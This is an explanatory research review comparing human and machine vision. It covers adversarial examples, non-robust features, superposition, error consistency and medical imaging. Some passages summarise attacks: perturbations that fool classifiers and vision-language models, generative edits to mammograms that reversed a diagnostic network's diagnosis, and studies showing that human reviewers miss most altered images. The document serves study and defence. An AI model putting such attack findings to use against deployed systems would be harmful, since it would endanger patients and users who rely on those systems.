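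To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every label looks wrong to a person. For example, they slightly perturbed a photograph of a dog until a standard network labelled it "cat", then added it to the new training set with the label "cat". On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an L2 norm of 0.5, or about 2/255 per value. They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

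| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random category and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong category and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the new network got 43.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs right, when guessing would give 10 percent. If every visible dog in training had the label "cat", a network that learned from the visible animals would call every dog in the test a cat. The new network must therefore have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

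Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model that helps explain why a network might rely on faint detail. In the model, two categories have bell-shaped distributions with different averages. The best classifier weights each measurement by the difference between its two averages divided by its variance.

A classifier might use two gratings to tell two categories apart. The coarse grating averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both separate the categories equally well, but if the classifier weights each grating by the size of its mean divided by its variance, the fine one gets ten times the weight (0.1/0.01 compared with 1/1). An attacker who changes the fine grating then moves the classifier's total ten times as far as one who changes the coarse grating by the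 same amplitude. Fine gratings in natural images are similarly faint. A person who cannot see the fine grating loses half of the evidence but is much harder to fool. Real networks are less simple than this example, and Shao and colleagues found that shifting networks towards low frequencies gave little protection.

### Features, bugs and shortcuts

Several researchers, including Gabriel Goh in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), tested whether the relabelling experiment isolates features that people cannot see. A perturbation towards "cat" might also add a little of what people recognise as a cat. A simple classifier limited to robust features reached 23.5 percent accuracy after training on the randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, so some recognisable evidence had leaked in. On the pictures with fixed wrong labels, it reached only 6.8 percent, below chance. The 43.7 percent result from the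 fixed labels is therefore more trustworthy than the 63.3 percent result from the random ones.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some perturbations contain no such features. He computed perturbations that fooled one network but not ten similar ones. At a budget of 8/255, they succeeded 98.6 percent of the time on the original network but only 0.8 percent on a newly trained one. Perturbations from an ordinary attack fooled the newly trained network 52.1 percent of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his perturbations, the resulting network labelled only 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. Ordinary perturbations gave 23.7 percent in his version, so the size of the original effect also depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

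Nakkiran also built a classification problem with no fragile features. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. A ResNet-18 that had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, was fooled by changes of 0.01. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, and forcing it to memorise the wrong labels made it vulnerable.

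Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that adversarial examples can also come from bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs will not be enough, because useful but fragile features will remain. They also said the data need not be the only cause, since some architectures may be better than others at learning these features.

How useful a feature is also depends on the training objective. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures rebuilt to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on ordinary pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, supervised training, which uses labels, kept 88 percent of the usual accuracy with robust features and 65 percent with non-robust ones. A diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures,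 kept 86 percent with robust features and 14 percent with non-robust ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. That may be too dismissive, because the features came from networks trained with labels, and a method that doesn't use labels is less likely to learn faint patterns that predict them. The result still supports the view that the training objective helps cause the mismatch. But changing the objective isn't enough by itself, since CLIP was trained on captions rather than category labels and still fails at a budget of 1/255.

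Training only to separate categories may also cause the opposite error. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes large perturbations that make a picture unrecognisable without changing the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network kept all of its correct labels with almost complete confidence, while a second network recognised only about 49 percent of the pictures. A pilot with five people also found a gap, though five is too few to measure it well. Adversarial training did not help, which makes sense because it trains a network to keep its answer, and here the answer should have changed.

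### How much does the architecture matter?

Ilyas and colleagues' other experiment counts against a purely architectural explanation. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that a robust network used. A standard network trained on these pictures in the standard way became noticeably robust on ordinary test pictures, which would not have happened if the architecture alone caused the fragility. However, Li and colleagues found that much of this robustness disappeared under stronger attacks, so the experiment shows that the data matter but not that they are the whole cause.

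An architectural cause could still lie in how a network stores what it learns. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, a layer with two dimensions can best separate three features by placing them 120 degrees apart. Raising one feature by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can therefore suppress "cat" by slightly raising the two unrelated features, without changing anything that looks like a cat.

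*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. It also reinterprets the relabelling experiment, suggesting that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) claims, more cautiously, that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

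The explanations from data and from architecture may describe two parts of the same process. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less interference. On artificial data whose robust features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. In photographs, the robust features aren't known in advance, so it is hard to check how well this account applies.

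### What people know and what they can show

Some of the mismatch may come from the conditions of the comparison. Firestone distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it can do under particular limits. A person with poor eyesight may know what a gibbon looks like and still miss one across a field. Veerabadran and colleagues apply the distinction to people and networks, which differ in eyesight, attention and the pictures they learn from.

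The eye accounts for some of the difference. Fine gratings that a network receives at full strength may never reach a person's visual cortex, so ignoring them isn't evidence of how that person recognises objects. But coarse stripes also make standard networks fail, and people see those stripes easily and still recognise the objects behind them. Even with unlimited time to compare two faintly perturbed pictures, people's choices followed the perturbation far less often than a network's did. A trial that let people first magnify the pictures and raise the contrast of the perturbation would better separate the effects of eyesight from those of knowledge.

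The task can also disadvantage either people or networks. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot output "a panda with odd speckle". People in a forced-choice task reveal slight biases that they would never mention in a description. In the masking test, networks had to classify faint grey photographs unlike those they were trained on.

A difference remains after allowing for all this. Veerabadran and colleagues describe the object in a perturbed picture as the predominant signal and the perturbation as a subordinate one. Both may influence people and networks, but the subordinate signal determines the network's answer and barely affects the person's. This looks like a difference in competence, because the network has the evidence for the correct object, but its training and architecture give that evidence too little weight.

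### Does scale close the gap?

Larger networks trained on more pictures have largely caught up with people at recognizing distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues reported this trend in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). By then, some networks were more accurate than people on certain kinds of noise, but people and networks still made systematically different errors.

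The older tests have since become less informative, because web-scale training sets contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories.

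The best models matched or beat the best people overall. They did much better on pictures with stickers, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. People did about as well as the models on the other three distortions, and beat every model on the strongest version of one, which broke the picture into bent vertical lines. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people favours the models somewhat, but the result is still a large change from the 2010s.

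The overlap between a model's errors and a person's was about the same as for older models, ranging from 0 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers suspect that the best models use cues that people don't, including background pixels. Scale has therefore improved accuracy without removing the mismatch, as we would expect from the argument about predictive features.

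Accuracy on distorted pictures is also different from adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues' formula links the two for random noise, but under it large gains in accuracy bring only small gains in robustness. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. A model can beat people on noisy or cluttered pictures and still fail when an attacker changes each pixel by 1/255.

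Changing a model's training objective may do more than scaling it up to make its errors human-like. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2024), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned image generators into classifiers by testing which label best helped the generator reconstruct a picture. The classifier built from Imagen had a shape bias of 99 percent, and the generative classifiers' errors resembled people's more closely than those of earlier models. Low resolution may be part of the reason. Imagen's base model works on pictures 64 pixels wide, which cannot hold straight stripes finer than 32 cycles per image, and Wolff and colleagues found that blur alone made CLIP's errors more human-like. These results concern shape and ordinary distortions, so we cannot infer from them whether generative classifiers resist attack.

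Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how scale affects adversarial robustness in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their best adversarially trained network classified 74 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90 percent, based on how it grew with model size and data, and that reaching that level by scale alone would be impractical.

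They then showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 percent. Some of the perturbations changed the tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fit, so a network that gives a new answer may be agreeing with people. This part of the limit comes from how the test defines a correct answer, so it is not evidence that high-dimensional geometry makes fragility unavoidable. The study with people was small, and larger pictures may have a different limit.

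## What does the mismatch mean for systems that should judge images as people do?

A developer who wants a network to judge images as people do must decide which kind of agreement matters. The network could give the same answers as people on ordinary pictures, make the same mistakes, respond to the same small changes, or put the boundary between two categories in the same place.

| Kind of agreement | Test | How a network can do well elsewhere and fail here |
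|---|---|---|
| Same answers on ordinary pictures | Accuracy | A network trained to resist attacks often labels fewer clear photographs correctly |
| Same mistakes | Error consistency | Standard networks matched people's accuracy on photographs, but their errors on line drawings overlapped with people's little more than chance |
| Same sensitivity to small changes | Masking noise and computed attacks | CLIP does well on many distorted pictures but fails at a budget of 1/255 |
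| Same category boundaries | Disagreement images and ambiguous images | Robust networks resist small changes but disagree with people about unusual pictures |

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still find different pictures difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure this. For each picture, they record only whether each observer was right or wrong. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share of pictures equal to

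c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency compares this with the share observed, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two unrelated observers who are each 90 percent accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of pictures. If they match in this way on 91 percent, κ is 0.5.

On cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. The score between people is the most that a model can be expected to reach, because people differ from one another too. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that some researchers considered the best model of the primate visual system, did no better than ResNet-50, with a κ of 0.066 with people. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so it made much the same mistakes as an ordinary classifier.

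*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ in terms of copying. Suppose one of two equally accurate observers copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. Then κ equals the share copied. By this reading, people behave as if they copied about a third of each other's results.

The score, κ, is harder to interpret when people and networks differ in accuracy. On silhouettes, people averaged 75 percent and networks 54 percent, so the two could both be right or both be wrong on at most 79 percent of pictures, and κ could not exceed 0.56. A network that never makes a mistake gets a κ of 0 when compared with anyone who does. A low score can therefore mean that a network works differently from people or that it is more accurate.

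Klein and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people. The gap between people and networks remained, but every network's 95 percent confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. With 400 pictures, an interval can span 0.2, about the size of the gap between people and networks. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer, chosen so that accuracy is around 75 percent.

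### Finding the boundaries between categories

Masking experiments show which random changes to an image disrupt recognition, but a network could match the human masking curve and still fail against a perturbation computed to fool it. A test of sensitivity to small changes therefore needs both random and computed changes. Neither method locates the boundary between two categories, which may lie far from any ordinary photograph.

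Disagreement images, like the controversial stimuli of Reznik and colleagues, are one way to look for the mismatch. The search for these images has to target the network being tested, because images made to divide other networks fail to reveal many of its disagreements with people. The search needs only the network's outputs, so an outside auditor could run it on a commercial system that reports its probabilities.

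Ambiguous images give a more direct measurement. For *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), Hu, DuTell and colleagues made a series of pictures that changes gradually from a duck to a rabbit. Their image generator represents a phrase as a list of numbers, so they could mix the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in any proportion. They used five mixtures, from 30 to 70 percent rabbit, and six settings for how closely the generator followed the mixture. They made ten pictures for each combination, 300 in total.

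People chose "duck" or "rabbit" for each picture. For eight ImageNet classifiers, the researchers added up the probabilities of the relevant categories and used only the balance between the two animals. They then fitted the same curve to people and networks:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − α₀))),

where α is the proportion of rabbit in the mixture, α₀ is the boundary and β is the sharpness of the change. An observer with an α₀ of 0.45 is equally likely to give either answer when the mixture is still 55 percent duck.

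The classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people, whose boundary was closer to an even mixture. Most classifiers also switched more sharply. In a second test, with elephants and rabbits, the classifiers' boundaries were again further from an even mixture than people's, but the difference was smaller.

An even mixture is only the midpoint of the generator's scale, so being close to it does not make an answer more correct. The difference between people's and classifiers' answers is more informative. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since ImageNet divides some animals into more categories than others, and from the generated pictures, which differ from the photographs the classifiers were trained on. A developer could use the same method for any two categories that a system must not confuse.

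### Mammograms without fine detail

Medical imaging is a more serious test because a network may be accurate for reasons a doctor would reject. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compares how removing fine detail from mammograms affects radiologists and networks.

Ten radiologists read the same 720 screening exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Each radiologist saw each exam once, at a filter strength chosen at random from nine levels ranging from no filtering to severe. Five networks, trained from different random starts, judged every exam at every strength.

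The filter multiplied the amplitude at frequency D by e^(−D²/(2D₀²)), where D₀ is the cutoff. At the strongest setting, the cutoff was one cycle per 4 millimetres of breast. The filter kept 61 percent of the amplitude of a pattern that repeats every 4 millimetres, 14 percent at 2 millimetres, and almost nothing at 1 millimetre. If a mammogram is 200 millimetres across, the cutoff is 50 cycles per image. That number is not comparable with the human channel for everyday photographs, because radiologists zoom in on small areas.

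No radiologist read the same exam at more than one filter strength, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the missing answers. In the model, the probability of a "malignant" answer depends on the type of lesion, the exam, the reader and the filter. This let them estimate the filter's effect separately from a reader's general caution or an exam's difficulty. They also compared each group's performance with its own performance on unfiltered exams, not directly with the other group's.

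The results depended on the type of lesion. Filtering made microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks, harder for both radiologists and networks to identify. It had almost no effect on how radiologists judged soft-tissue lesions, which include masses and areas of distorted tissue, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating malignant cases from the rest. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types, this difference between radiologists and networks disappeared.

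Seven radiologists also marked up to three suspicious regions in each image of 120 exams. For soft-tissue lesions, filtering only the area outside these regions harmed the networks' performance about as much as filtering the whole image, while filtering only the area inside them did less harm. Much of the fine detail the networks used was therefore in places the radiologists had not marked as suspicious.

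The finding for radiologists rests on few cases. The exams included only about 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions, and ten radiologists' readings of them, divided among nine strengths, come to about 33 per strength. A success rate based on 33 readings has a standard error of 8 or 9 percentage points, which makes a modest effect easy to miss. But the same radiologists got measurably worse on microcalcifications, which were about as rare, so a large effect on soft-tissue lesions would probably have shown up.

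### Artefact or sign of disease?

When a network uses a signal that radiologists ignore, the signal may be an artefact that predicts the label only because of how the images were collected. Makino and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma. This raised its false-alarm rate by 40 percent on outside data. People can see ink marks, so limiting a network to what people can see would not have prevented this mistake.

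The signal may also be a real sign of disease that people have not learned to use or cannot see. Forcing the network to see as people do would then throw away useful information and could delay some patients' diagnoses.

Retraining helps show how much restricting spatial frequencies would reduce a network's performance. When Makino and colleagues trained networks on mammograms with the fine detail filtered out, the networks separated malignant soft-tissue lesions from other cases about as well as before, so a developer could remove that detail for this task with little loss of performance. For microcalcifications, most of the performance lost to filtering did not return after retraining, so the fine detail carried information that the networks could not replace.

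A loss of accuracy after retraining does not prove that the discarded signal was medically meaningful, because removing an artefact also lowers accuracy in the hospital where the artefact arose. Testing in other hospitals, with different scanners and patients, is more informative, because an artefact of one scanner should no longer predict the label there. Such tests can still miss artefacts that many hospitals share, such as ink marks, so a plausible physical link between the signal and the disease is also valuable evidence.

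A signal's location doesn't show whether it is genuine either. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* concerns the "gist" of abnormality, a faint overall impression distinct from any visible lesion. A network separated mammograms with this gist from normal ones less well than it did mammograms with visible cancers. If evidence of cancer can be spread across the breast, detail outside the regions that radiologists mark may be genuine.

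How closely a network should match people also depends on its use. If it has to predict how drivers will read a road sign, human judgment is the standard, and signals that drivers cannot see are of no use. In cancer screening, the standard is whether the patient has cancer, and a network can be more useful to a radiologist if it makes different mistakes. If each misses 20 percent of cancers and their misses are unrelated, both miss 4 percent. With a κ of 0.33 between their misses, both miss about 9 percent, and with a κ of 1 they miss the same 20 percent. Following up every case that either one flags would catch more cancers when κ is low, but it would also produce more false alarms.

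Networks can be accurate enough for this role. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* tested an earlier model on the same 720 exams. That model scored a randomly chosen malignant breast higher than a randomly chosen non-malignant one 87.6 percent of the time.

### Can human reviewers catch altered images?

A network that relies on faint detail is easier to attack, even if the detail is a real sign of disease. One possible safeguard is to have people check the images. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean".

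| Perturbation budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

People missed most of the altered images, even though they knew some were present and were looking for them. Reviewers doing their ordinary jobs would rarely be so alert.

False alarms become a serious problem when altered images are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are altered with a budget of 8/255. At the rates in the table, reviewers would catch about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 6,900 clean images, so only about one in 250 flagged images would be altered.

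Participants were right about 60 percent of the time at 8/255, averaged over altered and clean images. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports almost the same accuracy, 60.8 percent, in a test with face photographs at that budget, and chance performance at 4/255. Since 4/255 is enough to fool many networks, inspecting images by eye is a poor way to find such attacks.

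Reviewers can do better by judging what the picture shows and comparing their answer with the network's. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that a medical expert may easily catch an attack with faint noise, because the network's diagnosis will contradict what the image visibly shows. This works only if the reviewer studies the image instead of deferring to the network. It also fails when the network is meant to find signs that people cannot see, because the reviewer then cannot tell a real discovery from a successful attack.

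Changes to the content of an image are a different danger. Zhou and colleagues tested mammograms in which a generative model had inserted or removed cancerous tissue. The edits reversed a diagnostic network's diagnosis in 69.1 percent of the cases it had originally got right. Five breast radiologists, asked whether each image was real, recognised between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes and correctly accepted between 61 and 100 percent of the real images.

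The radiologists then studied 100 real images beside their altered versions. On a new set of images, one radiologist's detection of altered images rose from 35 to 51 percent with almost no increase in false alarms, but another's fell from 44 to 27 percent. A third improved from 51 to 65 percent but also wrongly rejected 51 percent of real images, up from 35, and so had mostly become more suspicious. The training was brief and included no explanation, so better training might help, but these results give little reason to rely on radiologists to catch altered images.

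### Could small changes influence many people?

Veerabadran and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that someone could use computed perturbations to slightly influence a large population. A program can automatically generate images that push viewers toward a chosen impression, while viewers take the changes for noise.

If the 2-percentage-point shift measured at the smallest budget carried over to a decision on which a million people were evenly split, about 20,000 would change their choice. The effect would be smaller if most people already favoured one option. In a simple model where the shift comes from adding the same small amount of evidence for everyone, an option favoured by 90 percent would gain about 9,000 people per million, and one favoured by 99 percent would gain about 1,300.

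Even these figures are probably too high. In the paired tests, recognising the object did not help people choose, whereas someone scrolling past a photograph sees only one version and has other information to rely on.

The experiments also used categories such as cats, trucks and bottles. Veerabadran and colleagues say they did not test practical consequences, and they leave open whether a perturbation could make a politician look more trustworthy. The evidence supports a small sensitivity to image features that people and machines share, but it does not yet show that anyone can use this to change votes or purchases. A direct test would randomly show people either an original or an altered photograph and measure a decision they make afterwards. It would need about 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 50 and 52 percent.

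### What can a developer claim?

A robustness benchmark supports claims only about the kind of change it tests. The most robust of the four networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make their pictures labelled 79.7 percent of 1,000 ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62.3 percent under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. This result does not cover larger changes, perturbations measured by another norm, or unusual pictures.

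A high robustness score is no evidence that a network sees as people do. On pictures designed to make other networks disagree, the least robust of the four networks, with 42.2 percent accuracy under attack, agreed with people significantly more often than the most robust one did. The two scores come from partly different pictures, so the comparison isn't exact, but a developer who chose a network by its robustness score alone could easily pick the less human-like one.

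A high shape-bias score supports an even narrower claim, about how a network classifies pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects. The score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so the developer should also report how common those answers are. The score does not establish that the network recognises the overall arrangement of an object, resists attack or makes human-like mistakes.

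A developer who claims that one network is more human-like than another needs to name the kind of agreement, give confidence intervals and compare both networks with the human ceiling. If the claim is that a network draws the same boundaries as people, the developer should test it on disagreement images that target that network, using the categories it will have to recognize in practice. Developers of medical systems should report results separately for each type of lesion, because averaging across types hid the difference that Makino and colleagues found.
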